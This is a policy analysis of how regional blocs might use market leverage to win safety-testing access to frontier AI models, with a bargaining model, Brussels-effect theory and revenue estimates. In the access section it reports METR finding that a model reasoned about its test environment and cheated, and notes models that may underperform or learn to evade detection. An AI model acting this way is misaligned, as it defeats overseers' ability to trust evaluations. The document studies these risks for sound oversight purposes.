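# Market size as leverage for regional access to frontier AI models for safety testing

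## What regional evaluators ask developers for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most of them American, and several governments want to test these models for dangers such as skill at hacking. They can do only part of that without the developer's help. The developer runs the model on its own computers and decides who may use which version of it. (Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the exception.)

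Small states, unlike large ones, have little to offer a developer in return for access to its models and little to threaten it with. One remedy is to act together through a regional evaluator, a body that tests AI models on behalf of several states. The EU has one in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Regional evaluators for Africa and Southeast Asia are still a proposal. The idea's appeal rests largely on market leverage, the power to change a developer's decision by threatening its sales in a territory.

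### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for example by helping someone develop a chemical weapon or automating a cyberattack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish this from safeguard testing, which checks whether the developer's protections hold when someone tries to get round them. The two tests can give very different results, because a model may be able to break into a company's network but refuse every request to do so.

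The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two types of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second type simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

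The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. Within about a month, the institute had tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved another that its predecessor had failed to solve. An evaluator that gets access only once therefore soon has outdated results.

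### Levels of access, and why developers refuse them

Evaluation access is what a developer lets a tester do with a model beyond ordinary customer use. Nobody has settled how much of it is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what this means in practice. The paper proposes treating depth of access, information about the model and time separately, since a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another. This section uses a cruder order, running roughly from the least to the most burdensome for a developer.

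A tester can always start with a paid public account. This shows the model as customers use it, which suits some safeguard tests and checks on how the model behaves in different languages, but it is a poor way to measure how dangerous the model is. For example, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted product, but with added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When a request concerns hacking, or most of biology and chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells the user about the switch, but anyone who ran the British attack simulation through a paid Fable 5 account would still largely be measuring the classifiers and Opus 4.8. The current versions are split in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable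 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A government that tests a model through a public account also leaves its test questions on the developer's servers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, though it says it will not train on the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for testing environments that stop a developer from observing the tests, so that it cannot train its model to pass them.

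Regional evaluators also ask for higher usage limits. The limits on a customer account may prevent a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result, and they can make a model look less capable than it is. In the British simulations, Mythos Preview kept getting further as the institute let it process more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), up to the cap of 100 million per attempt. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, an attempt on that scale would cost between $1,000 and $5,000. Most governments could afford that, but getting permission to run hundreds of such attempts in a week is harder. Brundage and colleagues list "permissive rate limits" among the minimum an auditor should have.

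Developers have fairly weak reasons to refuse requests for tokens. One is that computing capacity is scarce, and Anthropic rationed Fable 5 among its own subscribers at launch. Another is that a competitor would also use high-volume querying to try to copy a model's abilities. Still, the testing organisation METR reports that several developers have given it tokens as well as access.

Removing a model's safeguards lets a tester distinguish tasks the model refuses from tasks it cannot do. The developer can disable the outer filters or provide a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. Either gives a better estimate of the worst case, in which an attacker has found a way past the protections. METR (2026) received a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading the chain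 of thought helps a tester tell real inability from refusal or apparent underperformance.

Even established evaluators do not reliably get access to models without safeguards. According to a reply in the comments under *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the evaluator Apollo Research did not have Fable without the classifiers that restrict AI research. A METR researcher wrote there that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure such research.

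Developers worry that this access could be misused. A dishonest evaluator, or someone who broke into an honest one, could use a helpful-only model to attack real targets, and a leaked record of which tricks defeat the filters would help other attackers. An evaluator's reputation therefore matters a lot. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Harry Law, who called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and credited UK AISI with "a proven track record". Law was guessing at Anthropic's motives from outside the company, but if he was right, the size of the EU's market had little to do with the decision to exclude it.

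Testing before release gives evaluators a chance to influence the release decision. A tester who finds a dangerous ability on launch day can only report it, but if they find it three weeks earlier, the developer can still strengthen a filter or hold the model back. Before Fable 5 went on sale, a bug bounty (a paid search for flaws) ran for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards across the board. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period.

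The length of the testing period matters a great deal. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given three weeks or less usually have to rely on their existing tools and find mainly the obvious problems. A developer that refuses a longer period is protecting its launch date. It also has the technical excuse that a model may change so much in its last month that the tester examines something other than the final product.

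The deepest level of access is to a model's internals. Partial access lets the tester see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or retrain the model on data the tester chooses. Full access lets the tester inspect and alter the model's internal states, and may include its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its training data and the software around it. Probabilities let a tester estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it to appear in a sample. Retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and work on internal states may uncover misbehaviour that questioning misses. Much of the evidence for these benefits comes from open-weight models, because outsiders rarely get this access to closed ones. Access to internals plausibly improves testing, but how much it would help with a current frontier model is uncertain.

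Evaluators probably need deep access to tell whether a model has become better behaved or has learned to avoid detection. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. If a later model appears better behaved, METR considers it impossible to determine why with a conventional test before release, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

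Giving testers access puts the developer's main asset at risk. A tester can work out a model's size and architecture from output probabilities alone, and fuller access raises the possibility of reconstructing part of the model or stealing it. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure hardware to protect both the model and the test, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

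Each step beyond a customer account also takes more staff time and exposes the developer to more legal risk. Staff have to negotiate terms, set up secure connections and answer questions, and the people who know how are busy. Privacy law covers some training data, and export controls may forbid showing certain information to foreign nationals. If the tester is a regulator, such as the AI Office, what it learns in a test could later be used against the developer in an enforcement case. The research on access does little to resolve this problem. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, excluded government regulators from their scope.

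Developers do give outside evaluators access, often without being legally required to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessors bring independence, specialised expertise and fresh perspectives, but insists that they complement internal testing rather than replace it. According to Apollo Research (2026), several companies have voluntarily given access before release. Developers may have gone furthest for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information.

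The developer sets the terms of such access. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight. A government that wants to publish its findings or act on them is asking for more than METR had.

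Developers do not always decide who gets access, because their home government can forbid them to serve foreigners and can apply pressure well before that. In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covering all foreign persons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic then cut off every customer. Until the department withdrew the order less than three weeks later, foreigners could not buy even the lowest level of access to those two models.

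### Buying a model, defending with it and testing it

Politicians and journalists use the word "access" for three different things. The first is commercial availability, meaning that a country's customers can buy the model. The second is defensive use, where a developer lets selected firms use a restricted model to find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers discover them, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose partners include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The third is evaluation access, meaning that a public body or its contractor may test the model itself and draw conclusions about its dangers.

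A country can have any one of these without the others. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview when ordinary customers in Britain could not buy it. When Fable 5 went on sale everywhere in June, buying it did not give evaluators access to the version without cyber safeguards. Being a careful tester does not secure defensive use either. A participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members for the critical software they ran, so the most secure research group in the world would not have qualified.

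Schaefer's account of the EU's dispute with Anthropic over Mythos mixes two problems: European banks could not check their defences, and the AI Office could not examine the model. A developer could solve either without solving the other. OpenAI was meanwhile offering its own cyber model to the AI Office, businesses and governments under a single plan. Giving the AI Office that model to use was a separate matter from how many tests it could run with it and whether it would see the next model before release.

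In June 2026 Singapore's media and technology regulator signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of obtaining frontier models for safety testing. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) notes that Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A reseller can provide the commercial versions of these models, but it is much less clear that it can provide a rival's model with the safeguards removed.

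A state that threatens a developer's sales to gain evaluation access puts commercial availability at risk, including for its own customers. The developer may instead offer a less demanding kind of access, such as a defensive programme for local banks, and both sides can then announce that access has been agreed. The question is therefore whether a group of states can obtain the higher levels of evaluation access (testing with safeguards off, testing before release, and a view of the model's internals) when its members cannot obtain them alone. Where a group does succeed, is that because of its market or something else?

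## How a large market can force access, and when pooling helps

Suppose a group of states tells a developer to let their evaluator test its next model with the safeguards off, or else lose the right to sell in their territory. The developer can compare the cost of agreeing with the expected cost of refusing. Call the cost of granting access C. Call the profit the developer would lose if the states shut it out L, and the probability that they would really do so p. A developer that cares only about money grants access when

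p × L > C

For example, if a ban would cost the developer $100 million in profit and it sees a one in ten chance of a ban if it refuses, refusing has an expected cost of $10 million. The developer should then grant access that costs $5 million and refuse access that costs $15 million.

L is easy to overestimate. It is profit rather than revenue, so a government has little leverage if the developer sells a lot in its territory at a loss. It also includes only profit from products the states can ban. A developer that keeps a model off general sale earns little from it in the territory, so states that want to test such a model have to threaten to ban the developer's other products.

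Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform argues in *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (Competition Policy International, 2025) that a ban hurts digital firms more than exporters of goods. An exporter can try to sell its goods in another country. An online service already reaches customers nearly everywhere and can add one more at almost no cost, so it cannot make up the lost sales elsewhere. This argument only partly applies to frontier AI, because every answer uses scarce computing capacity. A developer that is rationing a model among its own subscribers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, can sell the capacity freed by a ban to someone else. As long as the shortage lasts, sales figures overstate L.

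The market size needed to force access depends on what the states ask for. A market may be large enough to obtain higher usage limits but not a view of the model's internals. The developer may also worry that if it gives in to one group of states, others will ask for the same thing.

### When the developer believes the threat

A bloc's threat to ban a model is credible if the developer expects the bloc to carry it out. The developer will expect this if the ban would not hurt the bloc too much, which depends on the bloc's outside option, meaning what it has if there is no agreement. If its banks, hospitals and programmers can switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one of similar quality, a ban causes them some inconvenience, and the developer may lose those customers for good. If the developer's model is far ahead, the developer knows that the bloc's own companies will lobby against the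 ban.

The bloc should therefore carry out a ban only if it expects to gain more by holding out than it loses by going without the model. It would gain by eventually getting access and by making its next threat more credible. The models evaluators most want to test tend to be those with new abilities, which are also the hardest to replace, so the bloc is likely to have the least leverage over access to them.

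Pooling doesn't solve this problem by itself. When ten similar states ban a model together, the developer loses ten times as much, but each state still loses the model, just as it would acting alone. The states can bear a ban better only if they also prepare a fallback. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, recommends hedging with open-weight models and pooling capability by region, alongside negotiated guarantees of access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists portability among middle powers' needs. Portability, meaning the ability to change suppliers quickly, is probably the cheapest way to make a threat more credible, since a government can prepare to switch without building its own model.

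The developer's home government can also make a ban more harmful to the bloc that imposes it. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked any reduction of the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker EU digital laws, according to ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*. A bloc in that position has to consider the effect on its steelworkers before it bans a developer, which lowers p.

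Some people see this as a reason to act together. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, notes that the US threatened tariffs against countries that refused to revoke their digital services taxes. The paper argues that a coalition's coordinated tax would be much harder to veto than national measures. That seems right for small states, which a large power can pressure one at a time. But the EU's size did not stop Lutnick from making his demand of the whole bloc.

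### Ten small states: an illustrative example

In this example, ten states are each worth $20 million in profit to a developer, and giving an evaluator access would cost the developer $10 million. The figures are invented and serve only to illustrate how the parts of the model interact.

| Situation | L | p | p × L | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | $20m | 0.2 | $4m | Refuses |
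| Ten states together | $200m | 0.2 | $40m | Agrees |
| Ten states, with a consensus rule | $200m | 0.04 | $8m | Refuses |
| Ten states, with a moderately credible threat | $200m | 0.1 | $20m | Agrees |
| The same bloc after states worth $120m take separate deals | $80m | 0.1 | $8m | Refuses |

A single state would have to convince the developer that the probability of a ban, p, is above 0.5, while the ten together need only a p above 0.05. The main argument for pooling is that a large group's threat can succeed even if the developer thinks the group probably won't carry it out.

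A consensus rule can eliminate the advantage of pooling. Suppose ten states can impose a ban only if all of them agree, and each government is 73% likely to vote in favour. If they decide independently, all ten will vote for the ban only about 4% of the time, while at least six will do so about 90% of the time. Real governments influence each other, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but a bloc's voting rule could still matter more than adding several members.

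The states can get around this problem by agreeing on the rules in advance and letting a single body enforce them. The European Commission has a similar role for general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* says the Commission's enforcement powers, which start on 2 August 2026, include evaluating models and restricting them on the market. Such powers make a ban easier to impose, but the Commission still has to be willing to face the consequences, including any tariffs.

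Side deals reduce L instead. At a p of 0.1, the bloc's threat must put more than $100 million of profit at risk, which takes at least six states. The developer can therefore defeat the threat by getting five of the ten to leave. If each state will leave in return for free accounts and some training for officials, costing the developer $1 million per state, the developer can buy off five for $5 million and avoid spending $10 million on access. In the table, it has bought off six, and the remaining four put too little profit at risk.

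Each state has a good reason to take such an offer, because the package is certain and the bloc's demand may fail. If the other members succeed and their evaluator publishes its findings, a state that left can still read them and may get much of what it wanted. A bloc can forbid its members to negotiate separately, but then it needs a way to punish those that do.

Finally, C may be so large that how the states organise makes no difference. If granting access were certain to cause a leak that costs the developer $1 billion, every version of the threat would fail, because even a certain ban by all ten states would cost it only $200 million. The developer would normally expect a leak to be unlikely, but a 4% chance of losing $1 billion still adds $40 million to the cost of access, which is enough to outweigh the strongest threat in the table. A state with a bad security record could therefore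 weaken a bloc by joining it, if its officials would handle the model.

A penalty from the home government works in the same way. If the developer would lose more than $200 million in public contracts or fines by giving the bloc access, it will refuse. If its government has already forbidden it to sell abroad, it has already lost the bloc's market, so a ban would take nothing more from it. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, concluded from the US restrictions on Fable in 2026 that Washington could cut other countries off from frontier AI as "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy". He still thinks countries can build leverage and secure access deals. The model suggests that such deals would have to involve the US government as well as the company.

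### One evaluator instead of ten

Pooling also helps without any threat, because much of the cost of serving an evaluator, such as negotiating terms and setting up a secure connection, is the same whether the evaluator works for one state or ten. In the example, ten separate evaluators would cost the developer $100 million, while a shared one might cost little more than $10 million.

The evaluators save effort too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that cooperation on evaluation methods could let jurisdictions share and build on each other's results. The paper also warns that joint testing may require giving collaborators privileged access to models and infrastructure, which someone could then compromise. One shared laboratory is easier to guard than ten separate ones, unless officials from all ten governments can log in to it.

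A regional evaluator shared by ten states lowers a developer's costs only if the developer would otherwise serve each state separately. A developer that can refuse all ten spends nothing on access now, so savings give it no reason to welcome a shared evaluator.

Lower costs help more if the developer benefits from the testing. Suppose each state's evaluator would find flaws in how the model handles local languages, and finding them would be worth $2 million to the developer. That wouldn't justify spending $10 million to give one state access, but a shared evaluator for all ten would bring in $20 million of benefits, and the developer would agree without any threat. For states with small markets, this may be the more realistic reason to pool, because they don't need to persuade anyone that they would go without the model.

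### Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect

The idea that a large market can change what foreign companies do owes a lot to the law professor Anu Bradford. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU spreads its rules beyond its borders without needing treaties or other states' cooperation. This spread, the Brussels effect, is *de facto* when companies choose to apply the rules worldwide and *de jure* when other governments copy them into law.

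In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet:

1. **Market size.** The consumer market must be so large that few global companies can afford to stay out.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The jurisdiction needs institutions that can turn its market power into influence. Bradford regards building them as a political choice, since a large market does not produce them automatically.
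3. **Strict rules.** There must be the political will to regulate stringently. A company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell under looser ones as well.
4. **Targets that cannot move away.** A financial firm can shift its capital to another country to escape a rule. European consumers stay in Europe, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow European rules.
5. **Products that cannot be split by market.** Companies apply a rule worldwide only when a single version suits them better than several.

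Bradford says the analysis relies mostly on the fifth condition, and gives reasons why a company might not want to split its product. The law may not allow it, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The technology may make it difficult, as when engineers build privacy protections into the design of a service. Separate versions may cost too much. A company may also want the reputation that comes with meeting a high standard everywhere.

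In 2021 Bradford thought that only the EU met all five conditions. Asked about China, she said that regulatory capacity is tied to GDP per person rather than total GDP, and that Chinese consumption per person was still too low for consumers to worry about protective rules as Europeans do. If she is right, poorer states gain less by pooling than their combined GDP suggests, because adding another poor state to a bloc enlarges the market without making the average consumer richer. This may matter less for evaluation, because a regional evaluator needs some specialists and a secure laboratory more than it needs a public that demands strict consumer protection.

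### Siegmann and Anderljung's application to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They split a company's response to a strict EU rule into two decisions. The company first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or make another for the rest of the world. A *de facto* Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and also sells the compliant version elsewhere.

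The absolute size of the European market determines how much profit a company gives up by leaving. If it stays, the market's size relative to the rest of the world affects whether it makes a separate version for other regions, because a company with huge sales elsewhere can more easily afford one. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more.

A company that stays in the regulated market will sell the compliant version abroad if that is more profitable than building and maintaining a separate non-compliant version. The cost of a second version depends a lot on which stage of development the rule affects. A company can cheaply add a notice telling European users that they are talking to a chatbot and leave it out elsewhere. But if the rule requires a change to something basic, such as how the model is first trained, the company has to split its work early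 and run two versions side by side. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and it makes a single global version more attractive.

They also extended Bradford's list. A market dominated by a few multinationals favours the Brussels effect, because the companies can all adopt the compliant version without any of them losing ground to a competitor. Demand inside and outside the EU also matters. If European buyers can easily move their use of AI abroad, staying in the EU market is worth less to a company. If foreign buyers dislike the compliant version, the company has a reason to offer them a different one.

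Siegmann and Anderljung expected a *de facto* effect for parts of the Act, particularly for "high-risk" uses such as AI in medical devices, but thought it unlikely for uses that are mostly local or governmental. They judged an effect "likely for some" foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. This depended partly on whether the final law would cover such models, which it does, and partly on whether compliance would require early forking.

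Market leverage works on the first decision, which closely resembles the bargaining model because a company stays in Europe if leaving would cost it more than complying. The second decision concerns spillover, or whether people outside the EU also benefit.

### The critics, and what has happened since

Alex Engler was more cautious in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He expected strong effects for AI in products that the EU already regulated and for platforms that connect users across borders, such as LinkedIn, where it is hard to separate European data from the rest. He expected much weaker effects for software that companies build separately for each place, such as a tool for screening job applicants, because code is easier to adapt than a factory production line.

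A frontier model resembles both of Engler's groups. The developer trains it once and sells it everywhere, so changing the model changes it for everyone, but the accompanying paperwork is easy to vary by country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a disagreement over which matters more. Joel Christoph argues that a company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because it has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part. Iradukunda took the opposite view in 2025, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model throughout, and that adapting models to each market would cost so much that the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it.

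Both can be right about different duties. A rule that changes how a developer trains a model should spread beyond Europe, but a requirement to send a report to Brussels need not, though it might if other regulators can use the same report. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a laboratory's compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also interpret and accept.

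Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the Act will probably influence the world but doubt that this influence will be good. The EU modeled the Act on product safety law, which in their view protects fundamental rights only weakly, so countries that copy the Act will also copy this weakness. Their objection is consistent with the theory of market power, but it means that a widely copied rule can still fail to achieve what its drafters wanted.

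In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) was also sceptical that other governments would copy the Act. Many countries lack the expertise to apply its provisions. Others may deliberately avoid the EU's approach, and companies may lobby against similar rules elsewhere if they can comply in Europe with a separate product. He saw the EU's influence in Colorado's AI law and Brazil's AI bill, but South Korea and Japan had avoided the stricter requirements.

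Meyers defends the Brussels effect with reservations. He thinks Europe's shrinking share of the world economy, which critics cite, matters less to a foreign seller than how much Europe imports, and Europe imports more services than anyone else. But he lists cases in which companies changed their products for the EU alone. Microsoft, for example, made a version of Windows without its own media player and offered it only in Europe. He warns that companies will do this more often, or withhold services altogether, if EU rules make products worse for their users. In the model's terms, Europe's L is still large, but bad rules raise C.

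In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that the AI Act fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect, because it leaves much open and sets out procedures more than precise standards. Under experimentalist governance, governments facing an uncertain technology try different approaches, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work, instead of following a standard set by one regulator. If he is right, a regional evaluator outside Europe might learn a lot from the AI Office's methods, but it should not expect developers to extend the EU's terms to it.

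Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction is still untested. They expected the clearest effects from the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. Perugini recounts in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that the European Parliament approved a postponement in June 2026, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that the rules now start in 2027–2028. Nobody knows yet whether companies will apply them worldwide.

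Some evidence suggests that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the EU AI Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. This is weak evidence for a Brussels effect, since a company can cite the Act because it sells in Europe and change nothing elsewhere.

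The evidence on copying gives the theory less support. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators beyond Peru, which has passed two similar laws, and drafts in Canada and Brazil. Schwab and colleagues looked specifically at testing in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, none of the 19 had imposed a binding requirement on model developers to evaluate their models. Several had set up evaluation bodies, but almost all of these bodies lacked the power to act on their findings.

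### Why access for Europe does not reach everyone

If European rules lead a developer to train a model that is less useful to attackers, people in Lagos and Jakarta also benefit when the developer sells the same model there. Evaluation access need not spread this way, because the developer grants it to named testers under a contract with a particular body. The developer can give the AI Office a version without safeguards and refuse one to an African evaluator, and it saves money by refusing. Access is therefore about as easy to split by market as a product can be, so Bradford's fifth condition fails.

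Her other conditions still help explain leverage. Market size determines L, and customers who cannot move away keep L from shrinking when a ban begins. Regulatory capacity and the will to be strict raise p. A competent evaluator also lowers C, because the developer has less reason to fear a leak. The fifth condition may even have the opposite effect here. The developer can open one account without changing what it sells elsewhere, so the request is easier to grant than a rule that forces it to redesign its model.

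Evidence of leverage is therefore not evidence of spillover, or vice versa. The EU could get deep access for its own testers without benefiting anyone else. It could also fail to get access but still make models safer everywhere, if companies follow its rules on training.

Some of the benefits of testing spread to other countries. When an evaluator finds a way round a model's safeguards and the developer blocks it, every customer gets the fix. Published results also help other governments decide what to worry about. But an African government that wants to know whether a model helps fraudsters who write in Swahili depends on European testers, who may not have checked.

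Taking part in someone else's tests does not necessarily solve this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In each, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Swahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran a model. Adan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests independently. A regional bloc could divide the work the same way, with the richest member running the shared evaluator and the others sending it questions. States that join a pool to test models themselves would benefit from agreeing on who will run the tests, and who can see the raw results,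 before they let the pool use their markets as leverage.

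## What the European, Southeast Asian and African markets are worth to developers

L, the profit lost in a ban, is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which opened its accounts in 2026 in order to sell shares to the public. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese newswire item of 30 September (东方财富网, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). The public prospectus came out almost four weeks after that item, so the figure presumably comes from a confidential draft that leaked the same week as the item. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the draft to June.

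That third also covers Britain, Japan, India and every other foreign market, so any figure for a single region is an estimate. When Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, it called Europe its fastest-growing region by revenue but gave no numbers, as Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) noted.

### The three regions side by side

| | EU | Southeast Asia | Africa |
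|---|---|---|---|
| Population (rounded) | 450 million | 690 million | 1.5 billion |
| GDP (rounded) | $21 trillion | $4 trillion | $3 trillion |
| People of working age who use AI (estimate) | 80 million | 75 million | 90 million |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue at the rate of late 2026 (estimate) | $7 billion | $1.3 billion | $1 billion |
| Anthropic's lost profit in a one-year ban (estimate) | $3–7 billion | $0.6–1.3 billion | $0.4–1 billion |

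The user estimates use data from Microsoft (2026), which tracks the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts from anonymised activity on its own systems and adjusts for countries where fewer people use those systems. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The table applies the Global North rate to the EU and the Global South rate to Southeast Asia.

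National rates differ widely from these averages. France and Ireland were both close to 50%. Singapore reached 64.3% and Thailand 13.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The table's figure for Africa is an assumed 10%, roughly Nigeria's rate in the first quarter. iAfrica gives 23.1% for South Africa and about 15% for the next three countries, Namibia, Botswana and Egypt.

The African figure is the least reliable of the three. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and assigns them the regional average. The European figure may be too low. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish user numbers, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September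 2025. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a platform's count can include pensioners and people with two accounts, but it is odd for one feature of one product to have about 50% more users than the estimate for all generative AI products.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16,956 million, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The table divides a third of the annual figure, $23 billion, among all economies except the US and China (Anthropic doesn't sell in China) in proportion to GDP. On this estimate, the EU accounts for about 10% of Anthropic's total revenue, Southeast Asia for 2% and Africa for 1.5%.

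This method is crude. It assumes that the foreign share has not changed since 2025, and it probably overestimates revenue from Africa and most of Southeast Asia, which have fewer companies with large software budgets relative to their GDP. It may underestimate revenue from the EU. Meta gets 22% of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24%, according to Meyers's article for Competition Policy International, although both companies define Europe more broadly than the EU, and Apple includes India, the Middle East and Africa. If the EU provided 22% of Anthropic's revenue, that would be $15 billion a year, but it would also be two thirds of Anthropic's foreign revenue, which seems too much.

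### Why counting users overstates leverage

The three regions have close to the same number of AI users, and Africa may have slightly more than the other two, but the EU is worth about seven times as much as Africa in revenue. Most developers care more about revenue, so having tens of millions of users is a weaker argument in a negotiation than having high revenue.

Anthropic's share of use from a region can differ widely from its share of revenue. According to Anthropic, the US accounted for 21.6% of the use of Claude.ai, its consumer service, in 2025, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Nearly 80% of consumer use was therefore outside the US, but only about a third of revenue was. Taken at face value, these figures mean that revenue per unit of consumer use was about seven times as high in the US as elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the revenue includes sales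 to businesses and the usage does not, but a count of chatbot users leaves out those same sales.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of large customers. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Anthropic* that about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026 and brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the other 26%. On average, each large customer spent roughly $2.2 million and each small one $230. A government could therefore learn more about its leverage by finding out which of its banks, telecoms companies and software exporters have big contracts with Anthropic than by surveying its citizens.

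Free users bring in no direct revenue, and every answer they get uses computing capacity. A developer short of capacity might save money in the first months of a ban that mostly affects free users. These users still have some value, because some will later pay and others will persuade their employers to.

Populous regions with low incomes probably have more leverage over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and an advertiser will pay something to reach a person in Lagos or Manila who would never take out a $20 subscription. Anthropic has never sold an advertisement, and its prospectus gives no sign that it plans to (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). These regions' leverage over OpenAI would still be less than proportional to their populations,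 because advertisers pay much less to reach people who have little to spend.

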